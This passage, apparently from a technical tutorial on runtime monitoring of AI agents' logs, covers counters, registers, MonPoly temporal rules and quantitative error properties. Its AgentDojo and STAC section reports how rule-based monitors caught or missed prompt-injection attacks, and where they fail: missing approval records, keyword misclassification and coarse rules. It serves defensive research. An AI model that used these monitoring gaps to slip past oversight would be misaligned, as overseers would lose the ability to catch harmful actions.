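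This is a safety rule because every trace that breaks it contains a first refund that pushes the number of refunds above the number of approvals. The prefix ending with that refund is bad, since later approvals can't undo the violation. The rule has no good prefixes, because a long enough run of refunds after any prefix would break it.

Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025), in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications*, sort rules about requests and responses into six types. The types differ in whether several requests may be pending at once, whether one response settles all of them, and whether a response may come without a request. Only two types are not regular. In both, several requests may be pending and each response settles just one, as when someone puts two coins into a vending machine and gets one drink. The stricter of the two forbids more responses than requests at any point and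 requires equal totals at the end of the log. With approvals as requests and refunds as responses, the refund rule keeps only the first requirement, because the agent doesn't have to use every approval.

### Why no fixed number of states is enough

If m is less than n, a run of n refunds breaks the rule after m approvals but not after n. By the Myhill–Nerode test, an exact monitor must therefore be in different states after m approvals and after n. This holds for every such pair of numbers, so the monitor needs a separate state for each of the infinitely many possible credits.

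Every monitor with k states fails on some log. Suppose it reads k approvals, and we note its state at the start and after each one. We have k + 1 observations but only k possible states, so the monitor must be in the same state after m approvals as after n, for some m < n ≤ k. If n refunds follow each of these two prefixes, the monitor ends with the same output on both logs, although only the first, with only m approvals, breaks the rule. If the output is "violated", it is a false alarm on the second log. If not, the monitor has missed the violation in the first.

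Suppose a monitor has the states "no credit", "credit of one", "credit of two or more" and "violated". Two approvals and three approvals both take it to "credit of two or more". Three refunds should then produce a violation if there were two approvals but not if there were three. The monitor is in the same state either way, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

A Büchi automaton can't define the rule either, because it can separate prefixes into only finitely many classes, and the rule needs a different class for each number of approvals. So no LTL formula can express the rule.

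### One counter is enough

A monitor that can store a number of any size needs only the current credit, which starts at 0.

| Event | If the credit is above 0 | If the credit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *approve* | add 1 | add 1 |
| *refund* | subtract 1 | report "violated" |
| any other event | no change | no change |

On the prefix *approve, approve, refund, refund, refund*, the credit becomes 1, 2, 1 and then 0, and the monitor reports a violation at the third refund. *A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) opens with a monitor of this kind, which checks that a server grants no more requests than it has received.

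The refund rule and the request rule are therefore hard for different reasons. No monitor can give a verdict on the request rule, because the outcome depends on future events. We can always tell from the log so far whether the refund rule has been violated, and a finite-state monitor fails only because it cannot store enough information about that log.

The counter can also enforce the rule by blocking any refund when the credit is 0, since only a refund can break it.

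### Two finite approximations

A monitor with finitely many states cannot count the credit exactly once it grows large enough, but its designer can choose which kind of error results.

One option is to cap the recorded credit at some number N and ignore approvals while the record is at N. This takes N + 2 states, one for each credit from 0 to N and one for violations. The record is never higher than the true credit, so if a refund arrives when the true credit is 0, the record is also 0 and the monitor catches the violation. But the monitor also raises a false alarm when N + 1 approvals are followed by N + 1 refunds. It never adds back the approvals it missed, so over a long run its record can fall far below the true credit even if the credit rarely passes N.

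The other option is to stop checking once the credit passes N. This monitor is exact up to that point and then outputs "unknown" forever. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses the violation when N + 2 refunds follow N + 1 approvals.

With N = 2, the two monitors behave as follows.

| Log | The rule | Credit capped at 2 | Checking stops above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 approvals, 3 refunds | broken | violated | violated |
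| 3 approvals, 3 refunds | kept | violated (false alarm) | unknown |
| 3 approvals, 4 refunds | broken | violated, one refund early | unknown (missed) |

No finite-state monitor can avoid both false alarms and missed violations. Because it has finitely many states, it must be in the same state after m approvals as after n, for some m < n. Every further n − m approvals return it to that state, so it can be there with arbitrarily many unused approvals. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can therefore report nothing after reaching that state, because enough unused approvals would cover any refunds that follow. A monitor that catches every violation must raise an alarm if m + 1 refunds follow, even if there are over a million unused approvals.

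For a gate that blocks refunds, the capped monitor is the safer choice. It never lets an unapproved refund through, and if it wrongly blocks an approved one, the agent can ask the manager for another approval. For alarms, an operator could run both monitors. If the capped monitor raises no alarm, the agent has kept the rule so far, and if the other monitor raises one, the agent has broken it. If only the capped monitor raises an alarm, someone has to count the approvals and refunds in the log to find out which is true.

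### A million states in 20 bits

A counter that runs from 0 to 1,048,575 has more than a million states, too many to draw, but it needs only 20 bits of memory and a few lines of code. A 64-bit counter would take more than 500,000 years to fill at a million approvals per second.

A monitor can therefore have a huge number of states and still need little memory. The monitor for five-bit record numbers has over four billion states, but it needs little more than 32 bits, one for each possible number, to record whether that number has appeared. Ferrère and colleagues see no reason to restrict monitors to finitely many states, since in practice monitors are usually programs with plenty of memory.

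A programmer still has to decide what happens when the counter is full. If a 20-bit counter wraps round to 0, this erases more than a million approvals from the count, and the next refund causes a false alarm. If the counter stays at its maximum, the result is the capped monitor with N = 1,048,575.

### Monitors with registers

Ferrère and colleagues define a register monitor as a machine with finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each holding an integer of any size. For each event, it tests the registers, updates them and moves to its next state, using a bounded number of instructions. It reports a violation by halting when no transition applies.

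A register monitor's instructions determine what it can check. The monitor for the refund rule uses one register because it can subtract. If registers can only be increased by one and compared for equality, the rule needs two, one for approvals and one for refunds. A single register of this kind adds nothing to what a finite-state monitor can check, because there is no other register to compare it with.

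Ferrère and colleagues call monitors with these two instructions counter monitors, and prove that for every k, k + 1 counters can check some rule that k counters cannot. Their proof uses chains of events. For the office agent, a rule about such a chain could require each approval to have its own earlier request and each refund its own earlier approval. The monitor must then track two numbers, the requests not yet approved and the approvals not yet used.

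Since the monitor can only compare counters, only the differences between them matter. Two counters have one difference, and a third adds a second independent one. Among logs of up to n events, the number of situations the monitor must distinguish grows at least in proportion to n², but the number it can distinguish with two counters grows only in proportion to n. Extra states or instructions per event only multiply what two counters can distinguish by a constant, so two counters fail once the logs are long enough. Each further link in the chain requires another counter.

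This differs from the usual theory of computation, in which two counters can carry out any computation given enough steps. A monitor reads each event only once, as it arrives, and has to record what matters about it within a few instructions.

Suppose also that unused approvals lapse at the end of each month, and that the log records each month's end as an event. A monitor with one counter for approvals and one for refunds can set the credit to zero by copying one counter's value into the other. Ferrère and colleagues prove that no number of counters can check a rule of this kind without copying or resetting.

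Registers become much more powerful if the monitor can add them together. Doubling a register and then adding 0 or 1 appends a binary digit, so one register can store a whole sequence of events. Suppose the agent must write the same case number into its log, bit by bit, before every refund. The monitor can check this with two registers, one for the first case number and one for the current one. Counters can't do this, however many the monitor has, because there are 2ⁿ case numbers of n bits, while the number of combined values the counters can reach in n events grows only as a power of n.

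A monitor with six registers and addition can check every safety rule whose violations a program can detect, provided the monitor may report late. Some registers store events waiting to be processed, while the others run the program at its own pace. The delay has no general limit, so such a monitor is a poor guard against irreversible refunds.

If a monitor must give every report immediately, it can't check some rules even if its registers can also multiply. For example, it can't check that no record number appears twice when the numbers are written in binary and can be any length, because it can't distinguish all the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of earlier n-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one more number.

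Later work uses registers to produce numbers as well as verdicts. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) studies register machines that output a value after each event, and *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) adapts register monitors to output an interval of real numbers. For the refund rule, a monitor could output the remaining credit, which would be more informative to the manager than "unknown".

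### Monitors with a stack

Some rules require a monitor to remember a list in order. Suppose the office agent can hand part of a job to a sub-task, which can start sub-tasks of its own, and each sub-task ends before the one that started it. The manager requires every sub-task to leave the payment ledger locked or unlocked, as it found it.

A monitor can check this with a stack, a list in which it adds and removes entries only at the top. When a sub-task starts, the monitor adds the ledger's current status to the stack. When a sub-task ends, the monitor removes the top entry and compares it with the current status. In the prefix *lock, start, unlock, start, end, end*, the inner sub-task starts and ends with the ledger unlocked, as the rule requires. The outer sub-task starts with the ledger locked but ends with it unlocked, so the monitor reports a violation at the last event.

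With d sub-tasks open, there are 2ᵈ possible stacks, and for any two of them, some continuation of the trace breaks the rule after one but not the other. So no finite-state monitor can check the rule, and adding any number of counters doesn't help, for the same reason as with case numbers. Two registers are enough if the monitor can add, subtract and compare their values, because it can then store the stack as a binary number. If the agent's software limits nesting to 20 levels, there are only about two million possible stacks, and the monitor can store the current one in 21 bits.

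LTL cannot express such rules, but an extension called CaRet can. It adds operators that jump from a call to the matching return, or back to the innermost call that is still open. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Rosu, Chen and Ball, 2007) gives an algorithm for building monitors for a version with past-time operators. Decker, Leucker and Thoma build monitors for the future-time operators as deterministic machines with a stack. In CaRet, the type of each event determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. Aiba and colleagues note that this restriction allows two rules joined with "and" to be checked with one stack, which is not true of stack machines in general.

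### Limits on what a monitor remembers

The number of states doesn't determine which facts a monitor remembers. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that allow or block each event and remember only which events have already occurred, not their order or how many times each occurred. This is enough to enforce some real policies. One such policy classifies programs by what they do. Once a program has opened a network connection, it counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

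Fong proves that a monitor that remembers only the set of past events cannot enforce some other policies. Suppose a policy allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, and their prefixes. After *ab* and after *ba*, the monitor remembers the same set, so it must allow the same events next. It therefore also allows *abdc* and *bacd*, which the policy forbids.

These monitors also cannot enforce the deletion rule, although three states are enough to check it. After *approve, delete*, the gate must block another deletion, but after *approve, delete, approve*, it must allow one. The set of past events is the same in both cases, so these monitors cannot tell them apart. Seven event names give 128 such sets, so a monitor can have many more than three states and still fail to enforce this rule if those states record the wrong facts.

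Fong also considers monitors that can remove events from the set. If each deletion removes *approve*, the monitor can enforce the deletion rule. It still can't enforce the refund rule, because 128 sets are too few to record every possible credit.

More generally, Fong describes a monitor's memory by which histories it treats as the same. If one kind of memory distinguishes every pair of histories that another does, and at least one more pair, a monitor with the first kind can enforce every policy that a monitor with the second can, and at least one more. Some kinds of memory can't be ranked this way. A monitor that remembers only which sub-tasks are open can forbid sub-task B while sub-task A is open, but it can't forbid B once A has finished. A monitor that remembers only the set of past events can enforce the second policy but not the first.

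These comparisons depend on what the log records. If every event carries its position, the set of past events is enough to reconstruct the whole log, and the restriction no longer applies.

### When the buffer is full

Memory also limits monitors that hold events back. The edit automaton for payments and confirmations, for example, keeps a list of held events that can grow indefinitely. Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte (2013) proved that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the policies that finite automata define.

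*Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues) instead examines what an enforcer should do when its list is full. Discarding the oldest or newest event could make the output break the rule. The enforcer therefore drops only events whose removal leaves the state of the rule's automaton unchanged, and as few of them as possible. It also switches permanently to a "degraded" mode, which warns the user that the output is no longer complete. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* (Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron, 2023) extends the method to rules with time limits, where choosing which events to drop is harder because the passage of time can also break a rule.

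Suppose the list for the payment rule has room for three events and contains *pay, look up, look up* when another look-up arrives. The enforcer can drop a look-up, since look-ups don't affect whether a payment still needs confirmation. But if the list contains three payments and a fourth arrives, the enforcer has to drop a payment, and one supplier never gets paid. The output still satisfies the rule after the next confirmation, because the automaton is in the same state after one unconfirmed payment as after four.

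## Pay only a payee looked up earlier: a rule about data

Unlike the refund rule, which needs a monitor that can count, many rules for agents need a monitor that can remember names. Suppose the office agent may pay a supplier only after it has looked that supplier up in the company's records. A look-up never expires and allows any number of payments to that supplier.

The log must now include payees' names, with events such as *lookup*(p) and *pay*(p), where p is a payee. Without the names, looking up Acme and paying Acme would produce the same log as looking up Acme and paying Birch. The rule is a safety property over these named events, because every trace that breaks it contains a first payment to a payee that the agent had not already looked up.

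### Twenty payees, a million states

If there are n possible payees, the monitor must record which of them the agent has looked up. For any two different sets of payees, some payee belongs to only one, and paying that payee breaks the rule after one set of look-ups but not after the other. By the Myhill–Nerode test, each of the 2ⁿ sets therefore needs its own state, and violations need one more. For 20 payees, that makes 1,048,577 states. Once the agent has looked up all 20, the monitor can output "satisfied", because no later payment can break the rule.

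These states fit in 20 bits, one for each payee. We could also run 20 small monitors side by side, each reading only the events that name its own payee. To add a payee, we would then start one more monitor.

If new suppliers can keep appearing, there is no limit to the number of sets, so no finite-state monitor is enough.

An unlimited supply of names also complicates the definition of an automaton, because its transition table would need an entry for every name. *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) notes that infinite alphabets require infinitely many states, but that an automaton with unrestricted infinite states can recognise any set of sequences. Register automata are a compromise, with finitely many control states and a fixed number of registers that each store one name. The only test they can perform on names is whether two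 are equal.

One register is enough to check that the agent pays only the payee it looked up last, but no fixed number k of registers is enough for the original rule, which allows payment to any payee looked up earlier. After the agent looks up k + 1 different payees, at least one name is not in any register. The automaton cannot distinguish a payment to that payee from a payment to someone the agent never looked up, because both names differ from everything it has stored. *Towards Efficient Matching of Regexes with Backreferences using Register Set Automata* (Havlena, Holík and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar argument to show that no deterministic register automaton can detect whether some name occurs twice.

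They solve this by letting a register hold a set of names. The automaton can add a name to the set and test whether a name is in it, so one register is enough for the payee rule. But such machines are much harder to analyse in advance. Testing whether an ordinary register automaton accepts any input is PSPACE-complete, but with sets the time needed can grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

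### The rule in first-order temporal logic

With 20 known payees, we could write an LTL formula for each and join them with "and". Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can state the rule once for all payees, including those not known in advance. It adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"), which range over data values. It also gives each position i in the trace a time stamp τᵢ, so rules can set time limits.

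The payee rule uses the operator "once", written ◆, which looks back over the log:

G ∀p (pay(p) → ◆ lookup(p)).

An interval attached to the operator limits how far back it looks. The formula ◆_I φ is true at position i if φ is true at some position j ≤ i for which τᵢ − τⱼ lies in I. If look-ups expire after 30 days, the rule becomes

G ∀p (pay(p) → ◆_[0,30] lookup(p)).

If closing a supplier's account cancels earlier look-ups, we replace ◆ lookup(p) with ¬close(p) S lookup(p), where S is the operator "since". The new formula requires that p was looked up and that p's account has not been closed since. S can take an interval too.

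### How MonPoly keeps its tables

MonPoly is a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues first described its algorithm in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (2008). The algorithm stores the relevant past in tables instead of keeping the whole log.

The user enters the condition for a violation, as Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain. For the 30-day rule, this is

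pay(p) AND NOT ONCE[0,30] lookup(p).

Any value of p that makes this true is a payee whom the agent has just paid in breach of the rule, so the report can name that payee. Entering the violation also keeps the tables finite, because there are infinitely many names the agent has never looked up, but only finitely many of them can appear in the current payment.

The monitor keeps a table of payees, with the age of each look-up. When a new event arrives, it updates the table and checks the rule in four steps.

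1. Add the time since the previous event to every age.
2. Delete every row whose age is now over 30 days.
3. If the event is a look-up, add its payee with age 0. This row can replace an older one for the same payee, because it will expire later.
4. If the event is a payment, search the table for its payee, and report a violation if there is no such row.

| Day | Event | Table after the update (age in days) | Report |
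|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup(Acme) | Acme 0 | none |
| 11 | lookup(Birch) | Acme 10, Birch 0 | none |
| 21 | pay(Acme) | Acme 20, Birch 10 | none |
| 35 | pay(Acme) | Birch 24 | violation: Acme |
| 36 | pay(Birch) | Birch 25 | none |

For a formula φ S ψ, the monitor also deletes the row of any value for which φ is false at the current event, so closing Birch's account would delete Birch's row at once. In a formula with nested temporal operators, each operator has its own table, and the monitor updates the innermost tables first.

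MonPoly can also add up amounts. In its developers' example, a bank lets each customer withdraw at most $10,000 in any 30-day period. Alice breaks the rule by withdrawing $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the withdrawals are more than 30 days apart.

### When a time window limits memory

Without a time limit, look-ups never expire. The monitor no longer needs their ages, but its table permanently gains a row for every new payee. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because the monitor has to distinguish every possible set of payees. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, do not count a program as a proper monitor if it slows down as the trace gets longer, but they accept that growth is unavoidable for some first-order rules.

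The table grows with the number of different payees, though, not with the number of events. A million payments to the same 50 suppliers need only 50 rows. Basin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for formulas that finite tables can handle. If only a limited number of log positions can share a time stamp, the stored data is at most polynomial in the number of different values that have appeared, however long the monitor has run.

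A 30-day window limits the size of the table only if the number of payees the agent can look up in that time is also limited. With a limit of 1,000 look-ups a day, the table has at most about 30,000 rows. If names also have a maximum length, the monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory, so a finite-state monitor can again check the rule, although it would be very large.

MonPoly requires a time window for rules about the future. If every payment needs a confirmation within five days, MonPoly waits until the five days are over before it decides whether a payment broke the rule. It rejects formulas that contain "eventually" without a time window, such as the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. MonPoly's documentation uses "monitorable" in yet another sense, for formulas that pass this and other syntactic checks.

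By default, MonPoly also evaluates a log as if no events will follow it. This can produce a false report when the agent is still running. For example, if someone runs the tool an hour after a payment, it treats a missing confirmation as final even though one could still arrive. An option turns this behaviour off.

Large logs are manageable in practice. In a case study with Google, MonPoly checked two years of logs containing more than 26 billion events, split into slices that copies of the program could check in parallel. The payee rule suits this method because only events that name the same payee affect whether a payment is permitted.

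### Rules that are harder to check

MonPoly reports a violation when the formula fails at some position, which may be after failure has become inevitable. A monitor for LTL can always report as soon as failure is inevitable, but no algorithm can do this for every rule about data. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach prove this for a first-order version of LTL by a reduction from Post's correspondence problem, a string-matching puzzle that no program can solve in general. A program can still check whether a finite log, treated as complete, satisfies a formula, but this problem is PSPACE-complete for their logic, whereas LTL has a fast algorithm for it. MonPoly reports violations of the payee rule without delay, because a payment to a payee not looked up earlier contradicts the formula immediately.

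Some rules depend on chains of unlimited length. For example, an agent may be allowed to send files only from folders inside a folder called *public*. Folders can be nested, and the agent can move them while it works, so the monitor has to follow each file's current chain of folders upwards. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows that first-order temporal formulas do not in general cover such rules, and uses a separate specification for where data and actions may be.

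How precisely a rule can be stated also depends on the form of the events. *Tether* (2026) considers a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from a particular source and has not rewritten since. If the agent writes and copies files with dedicated tools, each event identifies the files involved, and the rule can refer to them directly. But if it works through a general command line, each event is a string of text, and the rule can only approximate the intent.

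### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues tested how well such rules work on existing records. They converted recorded agent runs into event logs and checked them with an unmodified copy of MonPoly, without running any agents.

Their main sources were AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each call looks harmless by itself until a final harmful step. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

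- destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it;
- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending data outside;
- operating or reconfiguring a device.

A script classified each tool by keywords in its name. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named *confirm_for_deletion* and then deleted the record. The script reduced this to an approval followed by a destructive action, and MonPoly reported no violation. In another chain, the agent sent data out with no approval in the log, and MonPoly reported a violation.

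MonPoly flagged the final step in 347 of the 483 STAC chains, or 71.8%. Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number. This agreement makes a software error unlikely but does not show that the rules were good. The other 136 chains ended in actions outside the five classes, such as changes to a calendar.

The detailed analysis of AgentDojo covers GPT-4o without any added defence. Attackers achieved their goal in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and the five rules flagged 1,354 of these. They also flagged 36 of 123 runs without an attack.

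| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| all | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Moving money is a normal part of banking tasks, so the rules flag almost every attack and most legitimate work. Travel tasks involve few payments or messages to outsiders, so the rules seldom flag anything. The harmless samples are small, with only 24 runs for banking, and the overall rate of 29.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%.

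In 1,012 of the 1,354 flagged attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, early enough in principle to prevent it. But legitimate actions may have set off some of these early alarms, because an agent under attack is often still working on the user's own task, and a run counts as flagged whichever action triggers the alarm. Kekatos and colleagues see the general rules as a way to choose runs for human review, but consider them too imprecise to block actions automatically.

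### Adding the payee's name

A legitimate banking run and an attacked one can contain the same calls in the same order: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, send money. They differ in who receives the money. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general rule on money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The new rule has the same form as the office agent's payee rule. They similarly changed the rule on sending data to flag an email only if the recipient is missing from earlier directory data.

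| Single rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| workspace: anything sent without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule removed nearly half of the false alarms in banking, but the monitor also stopped flagging about one in nine of the attacks it had caught. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376 harmless workspace runs. Neither rule could add a false alarm, because each flags only actions that the rule it replaced already flagged.

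The improvement is smaller when all five rules run together, because a harmless run may still set off another rule. For banking and workspace combined, using both data rules reduced the flagged share of harmless runs from 40.8% to 32.4%, and of successful attacks from 80.6% to 79.6%.

These rules rely on records of where a name came from, and those records are evidence only if untrusted text cannot create or change them.

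### Why the general rules ignored history

The five general rules are temporal formulas, but on these logs they did little more than search for risky actions. The condition for an unapproved deletion is

delete(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a).

If the log contains no approvals, ◆ approved(a) is always false and the condition reduces to delete(a). MonPoly then flags every deletion, which is the same result a keyword search for "delete" would give.

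This happened with AgentDojo, where none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs records an approval. Only 6 of the 483 STAC chains do. Neither collection has time stamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test rules with time limits. To show that MonPoly can handle such rules, they wrote their own logs. In one, exporting data requires consent less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepts an export 12 hours after consent and reports one 48 hours after it, although the action is the same. This shows that MonPoly's language can express rules with time limits, but not how often real agents break them.

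Better extraction would not recover the missing approvals. Every AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user cannot respond to a proposed action. STAC has several user messages per run, and a search of their text finds more language that grants permission. However, such language comes before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policies tell the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the user gave permission before such a change, so agent logs can contain approvals if the task allows for them. Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on τ-bench because its runs have no attack labels.

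Even a recorded approval helps only if the monitor identifies it correctly. The first list of approval keywords included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "slack". The script therefore treated calls such as *invite_user_to_slack* as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a related error with read-only tools, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%. Under other reasonable classifications of the tools, it flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

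### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent benchmarks record twelve fields for every event.

| Fields | What they tell a monitor |
|---|---|
| timestamp | when the event happened, for rules with time limits |
| actor, tool, action | who acted, and how |
| object, recipient | which file, record or payee the action concerned |
| source, trust_domain | where the data came from, and whether to trust that source |
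| approval_id, session_id | which approval covers the action, and which session it belongs to |
| state_before, state_after | what the action changed |

The benchmarks already include the tool and the action. A payee or recipient can be identified in 38.8% of the AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of the STAC chains, and an object can be identified in about a third of each. The software that runs an agent has all twelve fields when the agent calls a tool, so recording them would take little extra work.

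An approval number in each of the office agent's *delete* events would let a monitor check that the manager had approved that particular deletion. But if the manager can never answer the agent's proposals, the approval field will stay empty. Kekatos and colleagues therefore suggest a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations, in which users can give or refuse permission, with AgentDojo's labels for successful attacks.

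## The long-run error rate stays below one percent: a rule about averages

Some rules limit how often something happens instead of forbidding it. Suppose a reviewer marks every step of the office agent's work as *ok* or *error*. The manager accepts some mistakes but wants the long-run error rate to stay below 1%.

Let xᵢ be 1 if step i is an error and 0 otherwise. The error rate after n steps is Aₙ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. Aₙ may never converge. If the agent makes one error, then takes two correct steps, then makes four errors, then takes eight correct steps, and so on, Aₙ swings between about one third and two thirds forever. We therefore define the long-run error rate, or limiting average, as the upper limit of Aₙ, meaning the highest value that Aₙ keeps coming close to, which is two thirds in this example.

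### No prefix settles the limiting average

Take any prefix with n steps and e errors. If every later step is correct, the error rate after m more steps is e/(n + m), which tends to 0. For example, an agent whose first million steps are all errors can bring its rate below 1% with just over 99 million correct steps. If every later step is an error, the rate is (e + m)/(n + m), which tends to 1. The first continuation keeps the rule and the second breaks it, so no prefix justifies either verdict, and every prefix is ugly. The proof has the same form as the one for the request rule, and here too extra memory would not help.

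Unlike the request rule, this rule has no Büchi automaton. Suppose one with k states defined it. Consider a trace with infinitely many blocks of k errors, so far apart that the limiting average is 0. The trace keeps the rule, so the automaton accepts it. While reading k errors in a row, the automaton must visit some state twice, and we can repeat the errors between the two visits as often as we like without changing the rest of the run. Repeating them often enough in each block pushes Aₙ above one half infinitely often, so the new trace breaks the rule, but the automaton still accepts it.

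So no LTL formula expresses the rule either. LTL can require that errors stop, or that correct steps keep coming, but it has no operator that compares their numbers. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* notes that some researchers have added averaging and discounting operators to such logics.

### The last 1,000 steps

The manager could instead require that, at every point in the log, at most nine of the last 1,000 steps are errors. This is a safety rule, because every violation has a bad prefix that ends with the tenth error in some stretch of 1,000 steps.

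A naive automaton stores the whole window to track when each error leaves it. That takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, which can be encoded in 1,000 bits. Storing only the positions of the errors takes nine ten-bit numbers. Even the smallest exact monitor needs more than 2.6 × 10²¹ states, one for each way of placing nine errors among the last 999 steps. These placements need separate states because, for any two of them, some continuation breaks the rule after one but not after the other.

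A monitor that counted errors in separate blocks of 1,000 steps would need only about 10,000 states. But it would miss 18 errors in a row if nine fell at the end of one block and nine at the start of the next.

Any trace that keeps the window rule has a limiting average of at most 0.9%, so it also keeps the original rule. The converse fails, because an agent that makes ten errors at the start and none afterwards breaks the window rule but has a limiting average of 0. The window monitor also detects a change much sooner. If an agent takes a million correct steps and then gets everything wrong, the window monitor reports a violation at the tenth error, while Aₙ passes 1% only at the 10,102nd. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tension between single observations, which are noisy, and long-run averages, which can hide what is happening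 now.

### Properties with numerical values

A yes-or-no rule leaves out information the manager might want, such as how far the error rate is from 1%. A quantitative property Φ assigns a value, usually a number, to every infinite trace. The limiting average is one example, and an ordinary property is the special case with values 0 and 1.

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend the two classes to such properties by asking which claims about the value a prefix can refute. Write sup Φ(uβ) for the least upper bound of the values that Φ can take after a prefix u, over all continuations β. For numerical values, their definitions are:

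- Φ is safe if, whenever Φ(σ) < v, some prefix u of σ has sup Φ(uβ) < v. Every false claim that the value is at least v then has a finite refutation.
- Φ is live if, for every trace σ whose value is below the maximum, there is some v > Φ(σ) such that sup Φ(uβ) ≥ v for every prefix u of σ. Some false claim of this kind then survives forever.

Co-safety and co-liveness are defined like safety and liveness but with the order reversed, so they concern claims that the value is at most v. The response time in the table is the number of events between a request and its answer.

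| Value of the trace | False "at least v" | False "at most v" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest response time | always refutable | never refutable | safe, co-live |
| longest response time | never refutable | always refutable | live, co-safe |
| limiting average of errors | never refutable | never refutable | live, co-live |

For example, once the agent has answered a request after three events, its shortest response time is at most three, but its longest can still grow without limit.

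Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* that a numerical property is safe exactly when "the value is at least v" is an ordinary safety property for every v. They also prove that a property is both live and co-live if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes its value, which covers limiting averages in general.

The decomposition theorem also carries over, with the minimum of two values replacing the intersection of two sets. Suppose the manager scores the agent by its long-run share of correct steps, but gives it 0 if it ever deletes a file without approval. The safe part is 1 if no unapproved deletion occurs and 0 otherwise. The live part is the long-run share of correct steps if no unapproved deletion occurs and 1 otherwise. The score is always the smaller of the two. A monitor can track the safe part, but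 a prefix narrows the range of the live part only if it contains an unapproved deletion, which fixes the live part at 1.

### When finitely many states are nearly enough

Numerical values also allow a monitor to be slightly wrong. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç call Φ α-safe if, whenever Φ(σ) < v, some prefix u of σ has sup Φ(uw) < v + α, where the supremum is over all infinite continuations w. For any ε > 0, the upper bound on the value then eventually comes within α + ε of the true value. In a β-co-safe property, the lower bound eventually comes within β + ε.

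Their theorem concerns limit properties, which give each prefix of an infinite trace a score and derive the trace's value from the sequence of scores, for example by taking their limit. Suppose such a property is α-safe and β-co-safe and gives every trace a finite value. Then, for every δ > α + β, there is a finite-state monitor whose output after each prefix is within δ of that prefix's score and, in the limit, within δ of the trace's value.

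The proof uses the gap between the highest and lowest values still possible after a prefix. This gap never widens as the prefix grows.

1. Call a prefix unsettled if its gap is at least δ. Every shorter prefix of an unsettled prefix is also unsettled, so the unsettled prefixes form a tree.
2. Suppose the tree is infinite. Each prefix has only finitely many one-event extensions, so by König's lemma the tree contains an infinite path, which is a trace σ whose prefixes are all unsettled.
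3. Along σ, the upper bound tends to at most Φ(σ) + α and the lower bound to at least Φ(σ) − β. The gap therefore tends to at most α + β, which is less than δ. This is a contradiction, so there are only finitely many unsettled prefixes.
4. The monitor has a state for each unsettled prefix and for each prefix that has just become settled. In a settled state, it keeps the same output forever.

The proof needs a condition that the published statement omits. The score of a prefix must lie between the lowest and highest values still possible for the trace. Suppose the score is 1 when the length of the prefix is a perfect square and 0 otherwise, and the trace's value is the upper limit of these scores. Then every trace has the value 1, so the property is both safe and co-safe, but no finite-state monitor can track which lengths are perfect squares. Ordinary scores, including the one in the next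 example, meet the condition.

### A discounted error score

Suppose an error at step i adds (1/2)ⁱ to the agent's score, so the score is

D = x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + …

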